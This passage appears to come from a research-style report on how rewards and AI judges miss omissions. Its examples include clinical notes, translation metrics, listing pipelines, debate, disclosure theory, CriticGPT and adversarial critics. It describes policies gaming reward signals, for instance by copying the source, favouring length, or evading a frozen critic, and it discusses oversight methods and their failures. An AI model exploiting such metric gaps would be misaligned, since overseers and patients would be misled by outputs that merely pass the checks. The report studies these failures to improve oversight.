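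More recent work shows the opposite failure. *MaxIM* (2026) trains a model to update a summary as new text arrives. When the reward kept its informativeness term without the consistency term, the rate of contradictions in chat conversations rose from 4.3% to 6.5%. *SUMONE* (2026) rewards a summary for how well another model can use it to reconstruct hidden parts of the original. That reward measures both precision and recall, but it needs a length penalty because the highest-scoring summary might otherwise retain most of the original.

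The evidence that learned metrics cause omissions in translation is indirect. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) found that leading metrics failed to detect missing or added content. A model asked for a Chinese translation could restate the English sentence in English and score −3.1 on a scale from −25 (worst) to 0 (best). Training against such a metric led models to copy the source. *Translation with Thought* (2026) reports that after training on a similar metric, translations contained vague paraphrases and copied words, and their word-for-word overlap with human translations fell. Both papers show unfaithful translation, but neither shows that more of the source's content went missing.

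Liu and colleagues' fix targets missing content. A program matches words in the source with words of similar meaning in the translation. The reward includes a score that combines recall, the share of source words with a match, and precision, the share of translated words with a match. This works for translation because nearly everything in the source belongs in the output. If the same reward were used for medical notes, it would lead the model to fill them with small talk from the patient's visit.

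Some translation metrics also slightly favour shorter translations. *Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of translations that professional annotators had rated equal in quality. MetricX, a widely used learned metric, scored the shorter one higher in 56.4% of pairs translated from English and 51.9% of pairs translated into English. The paper traced a related penalty on longer passages to the metric's training data, which contained few long translations without errors. It tested only metrics, so we don't know whether a trained policy would learn to leave things out.

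### Critics that prefer longer answers

Reward models trained on human preferences often push a policy to include more. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarize Reddit posts using a reward model learned from human comparisons. It did better than models that had only imitated human summaries on every measure of quality, most of all coverage. Its summaries were also somewhat longer, which explained part, but not all, of people's preference for them. People who compare two summaries of the same post can see that one includes a point the other lacks, and a reward model can learn from their choices.

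A reward model can also simply learn to favor longer answers. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite work by Singhal and others in which a reward based only on length reproduced much of the improvement from RLHF. AI judges can favor length too. In the translation comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the longer version nearly 60% of the time. When Chen, Asai and colleagues used an AI judge's overall quality rating as the reward, the share of false claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10.

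A reward for length can prevent very short answers without preventing omissions. *LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a model for reaching a suitable length in long writing tasks. It also had to penalize repetition, because a model can easily reach the target by writing nearly identical paragraphs.

A policy may be unsure of an important fact. Suppose a patient mentions a possible childhood reaction to penicillin but doesn't remember it clearly. A reward for truth gives an AI scribe a reason to leave the reaction out, and the scribe can still earn a reward for length by describing the patient's weekend instead. If the rubric for the consultation lists the possible allergy, leaving it out lowers the reward, however long or accurate the rest of the note is.

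## Does listing the required content first let a judge find omissions?

An AI judge finds more omissions when it first lists the facts a medical note should contain and then looks for each one. But the best version that Fox and colleagues tested still missed almost two-thirds of the notes with an omission. Listing replaces one vague question, whether anything is missing, with dozens of precise ones. The result then depends on the list, because the judge never looks for a fact that isn't on it.

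### From transcript to flag

Fox and colleagues built the method as a pipeline of separate model calls. They credit the idea to MED-OMIT, which Schumacher and colleagues developed in 2023. MED-OMIT measures omissions in medical summaries by listing facts and weighting them by importance.

Suppose a patient with a sore throat mentions that penicillin once gave them a rash, and the doctor prescribes a different antibiotic. The AI scribe's note describes the throat and the prescription but leaves out the allergy. The pipeline would handle it as follows:

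1. A model reads the transcript, but not the note, and lists the medically important facts with the evidence for each. The list includes the sore throat, the allergy, the prescription and the advice to return if swallowing becomes difficult.
2. A second call audits the list. It drops duplicates, facts the transcript doesn't support and details no note needs, such as the patient's holiday plans. It grades the remaining facts as critical, supporting or peripheral. The allergy is critical, because without it another doctor might prescribe penicillin.
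3. A model from a different family receives the note and the numbered list, and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent. It doesn't see the grades, which could affect how hard it looks. It marks the allergy absent.
4. Another call looks again for every fact marked absent. To overturn a verdict, it has to quote the words in the note that state the fact, and a program checks that the note really contains them. The note has no such words about the allergy, so the verdict stands.
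5. A program flags the note if any critical fact is absent. The flag names the penicillin allergy and gives the evidence from the transcript.

The prompt for the first call excludes the note because a model that had read it might list only what the note already covers. A program searches the prompt for passages from the note and stops the run if it finds any.

In a test on 47 consultations, the first call listed an average of 39.2 facts per note, of which 37.6 remained after the audit. The second look reversed 79 of 299 judgments that a fact was missing, but this barely changed the overall results.

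### How many omissions did it catch?

Fox and colleagues also tested a cheaper method that puts the whole procedure into one prompt. GEPA, the program that rewrites judges' prompts, had produced a prompt telling the judge to list the important facts before checking the note. The judge could not reason during GEPA's search. The prompt performed best on the notes used in the search, where the judge flagged 9.1% of the clean ones, but on new notes the judge flagged 23.0% of those with omissions and 21.9% of the clean ones. When they let the judge reason at length, the same prompt made it the best detector in the study. With this prompt, the judge scores each note out of 10, and a note counts as flagged if it scores below 10 in at least two of three runs.

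The table compares both methods with the best of the eight ordinary judge designs. The last column gives the paired result for commissions, where 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Notes missing a critical fact flagged | Clean notes flagged | Paired test, commissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary design | 8.3% | – | 6.5% | 0.939 |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 39.7% | 2.7% | 0.661 |
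| Evolved prompt | 36.9% | 58.9% | 6.2% | 0.978 |

The pipeline is poor at detecting commissions because it checks whether listed facts are missing, and an invented examination finding doesn't remove any of them. Anyone who uses it also needs a judge that checks accuracy. The evolved prompt checks for both omissions and commissions, and costs about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline. However, the evolved prompt flags a note based only on a score, while the pipeline's flag shows a clinician which fact to look for.

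Listing helped less with a Gemini judge. The pipeline caught 22.1% of the notes with omissions, and an ordinary prompt without a list caught 16.5%, both with 2.1% false alarms. The large advantage of listing therefore applies to the GPT-family judge, which answered without reasoning in the ordinary designs.

### Where does the gain come from?

Unlike an ordinary judge, the pipeline has a list of facts and gives a separate verdict on each one. To separate the effects of these two differences, Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the pipeline's list but still asked for one overall score. They also tested whether extra reasoning could explain the gain. The table shows the paired results on 131 omissions.

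| What the judge did | Paired test, omissions |
|---|---|
| Gave one score | 0.570 |
| Gave one score, with the fact list | 0.634 |
| Gave one score after reasoning | 0.670 |
| Gave one score after reasoning, with the fact list | 0.699 |
| Gave a verdict on each listed fact, without reasoning | 0.786 |

The list accounts for about a third of the gain, and the separate verdicts account for the rest. This split is approximate because the result with the list comes from a single run, and results without it ranged from 0.508 to 0.603. Still, the judge gave 198 notes only four different scores, all nearly the same, even though the list supplied the right facts.

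The items on the list also need to be concrete. On the full benchmark, a judge that scored several general qualities separately reached 0.568 on omissions, and one that wrote and answered a checklist of about 25 items reached 0.647. A simple recipe that checked about 62 facts reached 0.817, but it flagged any note that didn't fully cover all of them, including 98.7% of the clean notes.

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen and colleagues found a similar effect when a model gave a verdict on each item. As in their review experiment, they gave a 72-billion-parameter model 15 words and a rule. Its F1 score was 0.48 out of 1 when it listed the words that satisfied the rule, and 0.71 when it labeled every word yes or no in a single answer.

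### Should one missing fact be enough?

A judge with a verdict on every fact still has to decide whether to flag the note. Averaging the verdicts makes a single omission hard to detect, because one missing fact out of 38 lowers the average by less than three percentage points. Average coverage was 0.953 for clean notes and 0.929 for notes with an omission.

On the 131 notes, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of the omissions with a 2.1% false-alarm rate. Flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate, using the same verdicts. Fox and colleagues devised this rule after seeing the verdicts, which could have inflated its result, but it caught 27.8% of the 162 omissions they hadn't used to devise it.

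The rule works only if the grades are sensible. Extending the rule to supporting facts raised detection to 59.0%, but it then flagged 35.7% of the clean notes, because good notes often leave such facts out. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, two language models grading without written criteria scored 0.18, while two that followed written criteria scored 0.66.

Even with the criteria, the grades may be too severe. A physician who helped write the study regraded ten facts that had triggered flags. The physician first called only one critical, then raised that to six after considering more context. All ten were clinically important, though.

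Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, recommend weighting each rubric item by its importance to the case and adding safety caps that good performance elsewhere cannot offset. Weights alone may not be enough. If a rubric has 30 routine items worth one point each and four safety items worth five each, an answer that misses only the patient's allergy, a safety item, still scores 45 out of 50, or 90%, but would fail under a safety cap.

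Jiang and colleagues cite a study by Ismail and others in which leading models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes items but only 32.4% to 41.7% of the safety-critical ones. An unweighted average could have hidden this difference. The study used just five deliberately difficult scenarios, so these rates may not be typical.

### Does the benchmark favour the method?

The pipeline lists facts from transcripts using the same model that Fox and colleagues used to build the benchmark, so its success might show only that it can reproduce the list of facts the benchmark is based on.

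They reply first that the simple recipe did as well on the same 131 omissions, scoring 0.801, although it used different prompts and a different model to list the facts. This answers the concern about one particular model, but not the broader concern that different models may overlook the same facts. If language models tend to overlook a certain kind of fact in a transcript, the benchmark will rarely delete facts of that kind, and the recipe may also leave them off its list.

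They also reply that a physician agreed with the pipeline on all ten notes where it disagreed with the best ordinary judge. One of these notes omitted the patient's allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin. The physician didn't know which judgment came from which judge, but was an author of the study, and ten notes is a small sample.

Real notes give a better test, because the researchers hadn't planted the omissions. They ran both methods on the 87 commercial notes with a verified omission and the 174 that had passed the audit. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with omissions and 22.4% of those that had passed. The evolved prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Both exceeded the study's limit of 10% false alarms, although some of these false alarms may be omissions the audit missed.

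After the researchers used these notes to set a stricter threshold, the evolved prompt caught 32.2% of the omissions with a 5.2% false alarm rate. The best ordinary design caught 29.9% with a 9.8% rate. Listing still helped, mostly by reducing false alarms, but it helped much less than on the benchmark.

When the pipeline flagged a note, it usually identified the missing fact. It flagged 45 of the 87 notes, and in 34 of these it named the omission that the audit had verified, according to an automatic comparison of the wording.

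### Facts that appear elsewhere in the note

Both methods fail when a note is missing the main statement of a fact but still mentions the fact elsewhere. Of the 57 benchmark notes like this, the pipeline flagged none and the evolved prompt flagged four.

Suppose the scribe leaves the allergy section empty but writes under the treatment plan that the patient can't take penicillin. The pipeline checks whether the note contains the allergy and correctly finds that it does. Under the instructions for a simpler version of the pipeline, the checker should accept a fact even if it's recorded in an unexpected section. But a doctor who looks only at the allergy section would still miss the warning.

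Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, which would turn the problem into one of misplaced information, but they haven't tested this. The list would need to include where each fact belongs as well as what the note should contain.

### Who checks the list?

If the list omits a fact, the later steps can't recover it, because the audit only removes and grades facts and the checker looks only for the facts it receives.

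Chen and colleagues found that language models are much better at judging whether an item belongs on a list than at writing the full list. They gave the models 15 words and a rule, so the models could see every candidate. The table gives F1 scores for Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The last column gives the scores when the model wrote a short program to apply the rule.

| Parameters | Lists the words | Judges each word | Writes the rule as a program |
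|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.26 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 7 billion | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| 14 billion | 0.48 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 72 billion | 0.48 | 0.77 | – |

The models programmed the rule almost perfectly, so a lack of knowledge can't explain their incomplete lists. Larger models wrote better lists, but the gap between listing and judging remained.

Fox and colleagues' extraction recovered 646 of 650 facts from transcripts, which seems to conflict with these results. Part of the explanation may be that the extraction was allowed to list too much. Before any trimming, its lists averaged 42.4 facts per consultation, compared with 24.1 in human-written lists. A panel of three AI critics also discarded three of the 30 test lists before the comparison.

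The extraction also found 13 important facts missing from the lists people wrote, spread over seven of the 30 consultations. But the researchers had written those consultations themselves, and extraction was harder from recordings of spoken ones. The first version of the extraction prompt produced unusable lists for 19 of 57 recorded consultations, partly because it turned garbled speech into definite facts. Several rounds of corrections reduced the number of unusable lists to four.

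For many tasks the list takes another form. One such task is writing a test suite, a set of checks that a program must pass. Chen and colleagues asked four Qwen2.5 models to write a test suite for each of 164 programming problems from its description. They then ran the suites on 1,560 correct programs and 904 incorrect ones.

The suites accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct programs. They rejected at least 94% of the incorrect ones, but a suite that rejects nearly everything will also reject most incorrect programs. Suites written by the stronger models GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 36% and 44% of the correct programs.

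Most of the faulty suites ran properly but required the wrong result. One problem asked for a program that separates groups of brackets and didn't mention malformed input. The 14-billion-parameter model wrote a test requiring an error message for such input, so its suite rejected the problem's own reference solution. The invented requirement is an error of commission, but it leaves correct programs out of what the suite accepts.

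Rubrics seem to have the same weakness. Chen and colleagues cite work by Zhou and others in which model-written rubrics were much worse than human-written ones because the models chose poor criteria, not because they applied the criteria badly. A reward for covering a rubric doesn't increase when the policy includes a point that the rubric lacks.

### What happens when a policy trains on an incomplete answer key?

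Chen and colleagues measured the effect with a task whose answers a program could check exactly. A 3-billion-parameter model had to give one number that satisfied a rule, such as being between 20 and 80 and divisible by 3 or 5. For each rule, a 14-billion-parameter model wrote an answer key meant to list every correct number. They trained one copy of the smaller model to give answers listed in these keys and another to give answers listed in complete, computed keys.

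On 60 new rules, the policy's accuracy rose from 88.8% to 95.3% with the model-written keys and to 97.2% with the complete ones. The complete keys did better in all six pairs of training runs, by 1.9 points on average. The gap was small partly because the model-written keys for the new rules contained 92.6% of the correct numbers and few wrong ones.

In a second experiment, the policy had to give a word with a particular meaning. The model-written keys contained only 51% of the words in the lists from WordNet, a dictionary database, and a policy trained on those keys scored 18.5 points lower than one trained on WordNet's lists. That gap probably overstates the damage, because the researchers also scored answers by WordNet's lists, which are incomplete.

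The policy kept giving correct words that the key omitted, though the researchers had expected it to stop. Such words made up 11% of its correct answers before training and 12% afterwards. Wrong words in the keys seem to have caused more of the harm. After training on the model-written keys, 18% of the answers that earned a reward were wrong according to WordNet, compared with 4% after training on WordNet's lists.

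So the incomplete key did not produce dropped modes in this experiment, but the runs were short, with a single pass through the data. With the KL penalty weight of 0.04 used here, the formula for the best policy would make a rewarded word exp(1/0.04), or about 70 billion, times more likely than an equally common word that earned nothing. The omitted words could still disappear with much longer training.

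### How can developers get a better list?

When a short rule defines the correct answers, a model should write the rule and let a program produce the list. Chen and colleagues' smallest model did this almost perfectly, but its instructions included the rule, and no short rule identifies the important facts in a consultation.

Reasoning before answering can also help. On the word lists, it raised GPT-5.1's F1 score from 0.67 to 0.98 and Claude Opus 4.8's from 0.88 to 0.96, perhaps because the models could check each word in turn. On test suites, Opus improved from 0.65 to 0.86, but GPT-5.1 did not. Writing a test suite requires working out from a description what a program should do, and more reasoning may also lead a model to invent more requirements.

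Asking a model to check its own work was less useful. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues combined ten lists from a model and had the same model judge every entry. The combined lists contained at most 55% of the correct words, and the final result was no better overall than a single attempt.

Checking the tests against something outside the model is more reliable. Chen and colleagues ran each test suite on a program they knew to be correct and discarded the suite if it rejected that program. Across the models they tested, the share of other correct programs rejected fell from between 58% and 92% to at most 5%, but they kept only 5% to 39% of the suites.

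The 5% figure is also somewhat optimistic, because most of the suites and all the test programs came from the same family of models. Suites by the 14-billion-parameter model rejected 1.0% of the correct test programs, but 6.4% of correct programs by other families.

Many of the discarded suites were repairable. They often tested sensible inputs but expected the wrong outputs, so the researchers replaced each wrong output with the one the correct program gave. For the 14-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of usable suites from 21% to 69%, and the repaired suites still rejected about 95% of incorrect programs. But this repair requires a correct program, and developers who already have one might not need the tests.

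Testing a list on a known good answer can show that the list is too strict, but not that it is too lenient. If an answer key omits a correct answer, developers will see the key reject that answer when they test it. If a rubric omits the allergy, a complete note still passes, so the test doesn't reveal the omission. To find it, developers would need to try the rubric on a note from which they had deliberately removed the allergy. They could use the notes in Fox and colleagues' benchmark for this.

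### The parallel with GANs

Listing the required content first resembles the GAN repairs that start from real data, because both begin with what should be there instead of what the model produced. The pipeline tests whether the note contains a fact from the transcript, much as an encoder tests whether the generator can rebuild a real image. This parallel is an inference from how the methods work, not an experimental finding.

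The two approaches seem to share a weakness, as we would expect if the parallel holds. GAN training methods that focus on covering the real data can produce less realistic images, and the pipeline is poor at noticing invented content. Che and colleagues kept the discriminator when they added their encoder to an ordinary GAN, and overseers would likewise need to keep a judge that checks accuracy.

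The same approach could reveal some dropped modes. In the interpreter example, the starting list would consist of appointments instead of facts.

The pipeline differs from a GAN in two important ways. A GAN's training data comes from outside the generator, and the goal is to cover all of it. A good note covers only part of the transcript, so someone has to choose which facts matter. In the pipeline, a model makes that choice, and it can omit facts too. The error in a rebuilt image also shows how to change the generator, whereas the pipeline's verdict only identifies the missing fact. Another step has to add that fact to the note or turn the verdict into a reward.

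The parallel fails for open-ended tasks, which have no source to draw a list from. If a patient asks a chatbot how to prepare for pregnancy, the judge has to write the list from its own knowledge. When the same model writes both the answer and the list, a warning it doesn't think of is likely to be missing from both, and the answer will pass every check. A clinical guideline or a specialist's checklist could replace the transcript for familiar questions, but neither may exist for a new research question.

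## Can an opposing AI point out what was left out?

An opposing AI can turn an omission into a claim that a judge can check. A judge who reads a medical note alone has to think of the patient's penicillin allergy before looking for it, and AI judges usually don't. If an opponent states that the patient reported a rash after penicillin and that the note doesn't mention it, the judge only has to check those two statements. In theory, this works even if the judge never wonders what is missing, provided that the opponent knows the fact, can prove it and gains by raising it. Experiments show that opponents sometimes help judges reach correct verdicts, but the published scores don't separate omissions from other errors.

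### The passport problem

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose it. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, which Bob left out. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of either fact, but can weigh both after the debaters raise them.

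The debaters leave out some things that bear on the choice, such as Bali's nicer beaches. Good play follows a single line of argument, and a debater who switches loses. Debate should therefore reveal an omission that would change the verdict, but it won't necessarily reveal the others. If a note is missing five facts, the first could decide the debate and the other four might never come up. That may be enough for training, because a policy that fixes the first omission will face an objection about the second in a later debate. But a clinician who has to correct that note needs all five.

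### What a suspicious judge can infer from silence

Economists have long studied when a seller who knows a product's faults will tell the buyer about them. In models published by Grossman and by Milgrom in 1981, the seller can stay silent but can't lie. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes their result as "unraveling", meaning that a seller who can prove any true claim reveals all the evidence.

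Suppose a product's quality is a number from 1 to 5, with each number equally likely. The seller knows the number and wants the buyer to guess high, while the buyer wants to guess correctly.

1. If every seller stayed silent, the buyer would guess the average, 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 do better by revealing it.
2. Silence now means 1, 2 or 3, so the buyer guesses 2. Sellers with a 3 do better by revealing it.
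3. Silence now means 1 or 2, so the buyer guesses 1.5, and sellers with a 2 reveal it too.

Any seller with something better than a 1 has a reason to disclose it, so the buyer can assume that a silent seller has a 1. A judge who assumes the worst about undisclosed information can reason the same way without an opponent.

The argument fails when the buyer can't be sure that the seller has anything to reveal. Suppose half the sellers don't know their number and can't prove that they don't. A silent seller may then be one of these, and the buyer's best guess after silence is about 2.6. Sellers with a 1 or a 2 now gain by staying silent. Medical notes are closer to this case. Many patients have no allergy to report, so a note that mentions none looks normal, and a judge who assumed the worst would reject many good notes.

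### Why an opponent can protect a naive judge

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition among the parties could replace suspicion on the decision maker's part. They found that competition generally isn't enough when the decision maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, but that it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica give a more exact condition, which is that all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known.

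Suppose a naive buyer guesses 3 whenever nobody reveals the number, and a rival who also knows the number wants a low guess. The seller reveals the number if it is 4 or 5, and the rival reveals it if it is 1 or 2. If it is 3, the naive guess is already right. The buyer is never wrong, because whenever the guess would be wrong, the seller or the rival gains by correcting it.

AI debate has this opposition built into its rewards, but the result depends on several conditions:

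- The judge must be able to verify what the opponent raises. A transcript makes this possible for a missing allergy. Without one, an opponent could invent an omission.
- The opponent must know the fact. If the rival knew the number only 60% of the time, the buyer would guess too high in 16% of all cases.
- One of the parties must gain from raising the fact. Neither Alice nor Bob has a reason to mention that Alaska and Bali are both too expensive. An opponent who only attacks one answer avoids this problem.
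- Raising a fact must cost little. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, showed that when disclosure is costly, each sender may reveal less because others are revealing information, and extra senders can leave the receiver worse off.

Word limits may restrict how many objections an AI debater can raise. Kenton and colleagues used prompts that limited a debater's visible response to 150 words, so one objection could leave no room for another.

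### Do people distrust silence?

People trust silence more than the theory assumes. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), volunteers played a simple disclosure game. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld, at least without repeated feedback.

Sheth (2019), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, tested whether competition leads people to disclose more information. In an experiment with 173 participants, senders received a number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it, and receivers guessed the numbers that stayed hidden. Some receivers faced one sender and others faced two. With two senders, the receiver also chose a favourite, who had a 75% chance of being the one who earned money in that round.

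| Sender's number | Revealed by a single sender | Revealed by competing senders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 8.7% |
| 2 | 24.6% | 41.3% |
| 3 | 71.4% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 91.1% | 97.7% |
| 5 | 97.1% | 98.2% |

Competing senders revealed 2s, 3s and 4s significantly more often, and receivers earned more as a result, although their guesses about hidden numbers were no more sceptical than before. This partly supports the idea that competition can help a naive judge. But an opponent in a debate has to expose what the other side is hiding, and no sender could do this because each knew only their own number. Sheth also cites an auction experiment by Penczynski and Zhang in which competition increased disclosure but left buyers no better off.

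There is less evidence about how AI judges treat silence. The judges that passed most of the incomplete medical notes did not assume the worst about what was missing. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had language models act as the court in historical London criminal trials. The larger models updated their beliefs roughly as probability theory recommends. But every model eventually received all the evidence, so the experiment doesn't show what they would infer from a prosecutor's silence.

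### When does debate help a judge?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews early debate experiments with language models. In several, the debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't, and debate did better than consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. When the judge had all the information, debate didn't consistently do better than the judge answering alone.

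*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests that some of the early gains came from retrieving evidence, not from checking it better. That is mildly encouraging for omissions, because a debater who points out a missing fact is also retrieving evidence. But the judges in those experiments could not get the evidence any other way, whereas a judge with a transcript could find the missing allergy in it and often doesn't.

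The same paper tested debate with nothing hidden. A stronger model, the proposer, wrote a program or solved a visual puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with its answer. A weaker judge then decided whether the answer was correct. The table shows how much higher the judge's F1 score was than when the proposer argued alone. The score gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) |
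|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 (not significant) |

Where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. Judges in those pairings accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the objections instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits disclosure theory, which requires that the opponent be informed and that the judge be able to verify claims.

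Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, since most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Bob's reply about the expedited passport would therefore have mattered little in these tasks. A reply might matter more for omissions, where the obvious defence is that the missing fact appears elsewhere or wasn't needed.

Carro and colleagues tested human judges as well as AI judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements about unfamiliar technologies, such as supersonic aircraft, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the technology. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI advocate, their accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

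Even after a debate, people chose the wrong statement more than 40% of the time. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance. These models knew most of the answers beforehand, so a debate had less room to improve their accuracy.

All of these scores depend on whether the judge reached the right verdict. A program can fail because it never handles an empty list, which is an omission, or because it adds two numbers it should multiply, and both count as wrong. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics debates, the judge assessed the final answer, so a solution that skipped a necessary step could still pass.

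A direct test could use the medical notes from which Fox and colleagues removed one fact. An opponent with access to the transcript would argue against each note, and researchers would count how often the judge rejected it. They would also have to run the same debates on the unaltered notes, because an opponent rewarded for winning will find something to object to in those too.

### Bugs found and bugs invented

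OpenAI ran into this problem in 2024 with CriticGPT, a GPT-4-based critic that McAleese and colleagues trained to find bugs in code. To get examples with known faults, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers. The contractors checked that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three tries, then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

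CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. It also invented problems and raised trivial complaints much more often than they did. Critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a bug, but also more likely to include a false claim.

The researchers made this trade-off adjustable with a search program that generated candidate critiques and gave each one the reward model's score plus a bonus for every passage it commented on. A larger bonus produced longer critiques that caught more bugs but also made more false claims. The researchers didn't know which balance would be best for training another model. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques did better than this trade-off allowed, catching about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone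 while reporting fewer imaginary ones.

CriticGPT also found faults in answers that a person had called flawless. When it flagged a problem in one of these answers, a second person agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers who saw no critique rated such answers poorly 6% of the time. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so the comparison doesn't show how common faults were in the whole set.

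CriticGPT attached each comment to a quoted section of the answer, a format that probably works better for wrong content than for missing content. A programmer can usually quote the line where a missing check belongs, but a reviewer may find nothing to quote in a medical note that never mentions allergies.

### Letting an outside check decide

*RLAC* (2025) proposes a way to stop a critic from profiting from invented faults. The name stands for reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic, and the training works as follows:

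1. The generator, a language model, writes several answers to a prompt.
2. For each answer, the critic names one point that it expects to fail, such as a false date or an input that a program handles wrongly.
3. An outside check rules on that point, for example by consulting Wikipedia or running the program.
4. If the answer fails on that point, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0. Otherwise the generator earns 1 and the critic 0. Both models train on the results.

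Let R(a, c) be 1 if answer a meets requirement c and 0 if it doesn't. The generator's goal is to maximize the average of

min over c of R(a, c),

which is 1 only if the answer meets every requirement. A perfect critic would always name an unmet requirement if there was one, so nobody would have to check the others. In training Qwen3-8B to write eight-sentence biographies, RLAC used about 77,000 fact checks, compared with 439,000 for a method that checked every fact.

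But in the biography task, the critic can only name a fact that appears in the text. It can object to a wrong birth year, but not to a biography of Marie Curie that leaves out her Nobel Prizes. The table shows results for the smaller Qwen3-4B with a critic that trained alongside it and with a frozen critic.

| Training | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
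| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Critic trained alongside | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

With a frozen critic, the generator stated fewer true facts, as other policies did when developers rewarded only truth. Training the critic prevented this. The paper attributes the difference to the generator learning to evade the frozen critic's fixed patterns. The counts don't show whether the biographies included the most important facts, and the fixed length of eight sentences gave the generator less room to leave facts out.

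In the programming task, the critic proposes test cases, so it can expose some omissions, such as a program that never handles empty input. The share of a frozen critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while a trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The generator solved 91.5% of the problems in a standard benchmark before training, 92.1% after training with the frozen critic, and 93.3% after training with the trained critic. The benchmark has 164 problems, so the difference between the two critics is two problems.

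RLAC could in principle handle omissions in medical notes. The critic would name a fact from the transcript, and an outside check would confirm that the transcript contains it and the note doesn't. But every concise note leaves something out, so the critic could always win by naming a trivial fact, such as the patient's weekend plans, and the scribe could only prevent this by copying the whole transcript. The check would therefore also have to judge whether the missing fact matters, as the grades did in the listing pipeline. Using a critic would still reduce the grading, because only the facts it raises would need grades, rather than a complete list.

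*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes another way to discourage trivial objections. The critic is rewarded only if it identifies a real weakness, the other model follows its advice in a revised answer, and the revision improves on that weakness. For a medical note, this would mean adding the allergy and checking whether the note improved. The judge would then compare two versions and wouldn't have to detect the omission itself. But it would still have to recognize the improvement, and Fox and colleagues' judges often gave complete and incomplete notes the same score.

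### What if both models have the same gap?

Disclosure theory concerns facts that a party knows and prefers not to mention. A chatbot may instead leave out a warning because it never considered one, and an opposing AI with the same gap can't supply it.

Suppose a chatbot and its opponent each fail to think of a necessary warning in 20% of answers. If their failures are independent, both miss the warning in only 4% of answers. If the opponent fails in 80% of the cases where the chatbot does, both miss it in 16%, so the debate barely helps.

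The evidence suggests that models share many gaps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The rate was higher for models that had the same developer or architecture, or were similar in size. In one test, two related Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, so a more accurate opponent may not make more independent errors than a weak one.

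Choosing an opponent from another company helps less than one might hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about events with known outcomes, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures probably exaggerate how similar the models are, because each error is the difference between a forecast and the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. For example, two forecasters who independently gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors.

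An older example avoids that problem. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models it tested got the same 160 questions wrong on a difficult multiple-choice test of more than 12,000 questions. On seven of these questions, at least 36 models chose the same one of the nine wrong answers. Some of these questions may have faulty answer keys, and newer models would do better.

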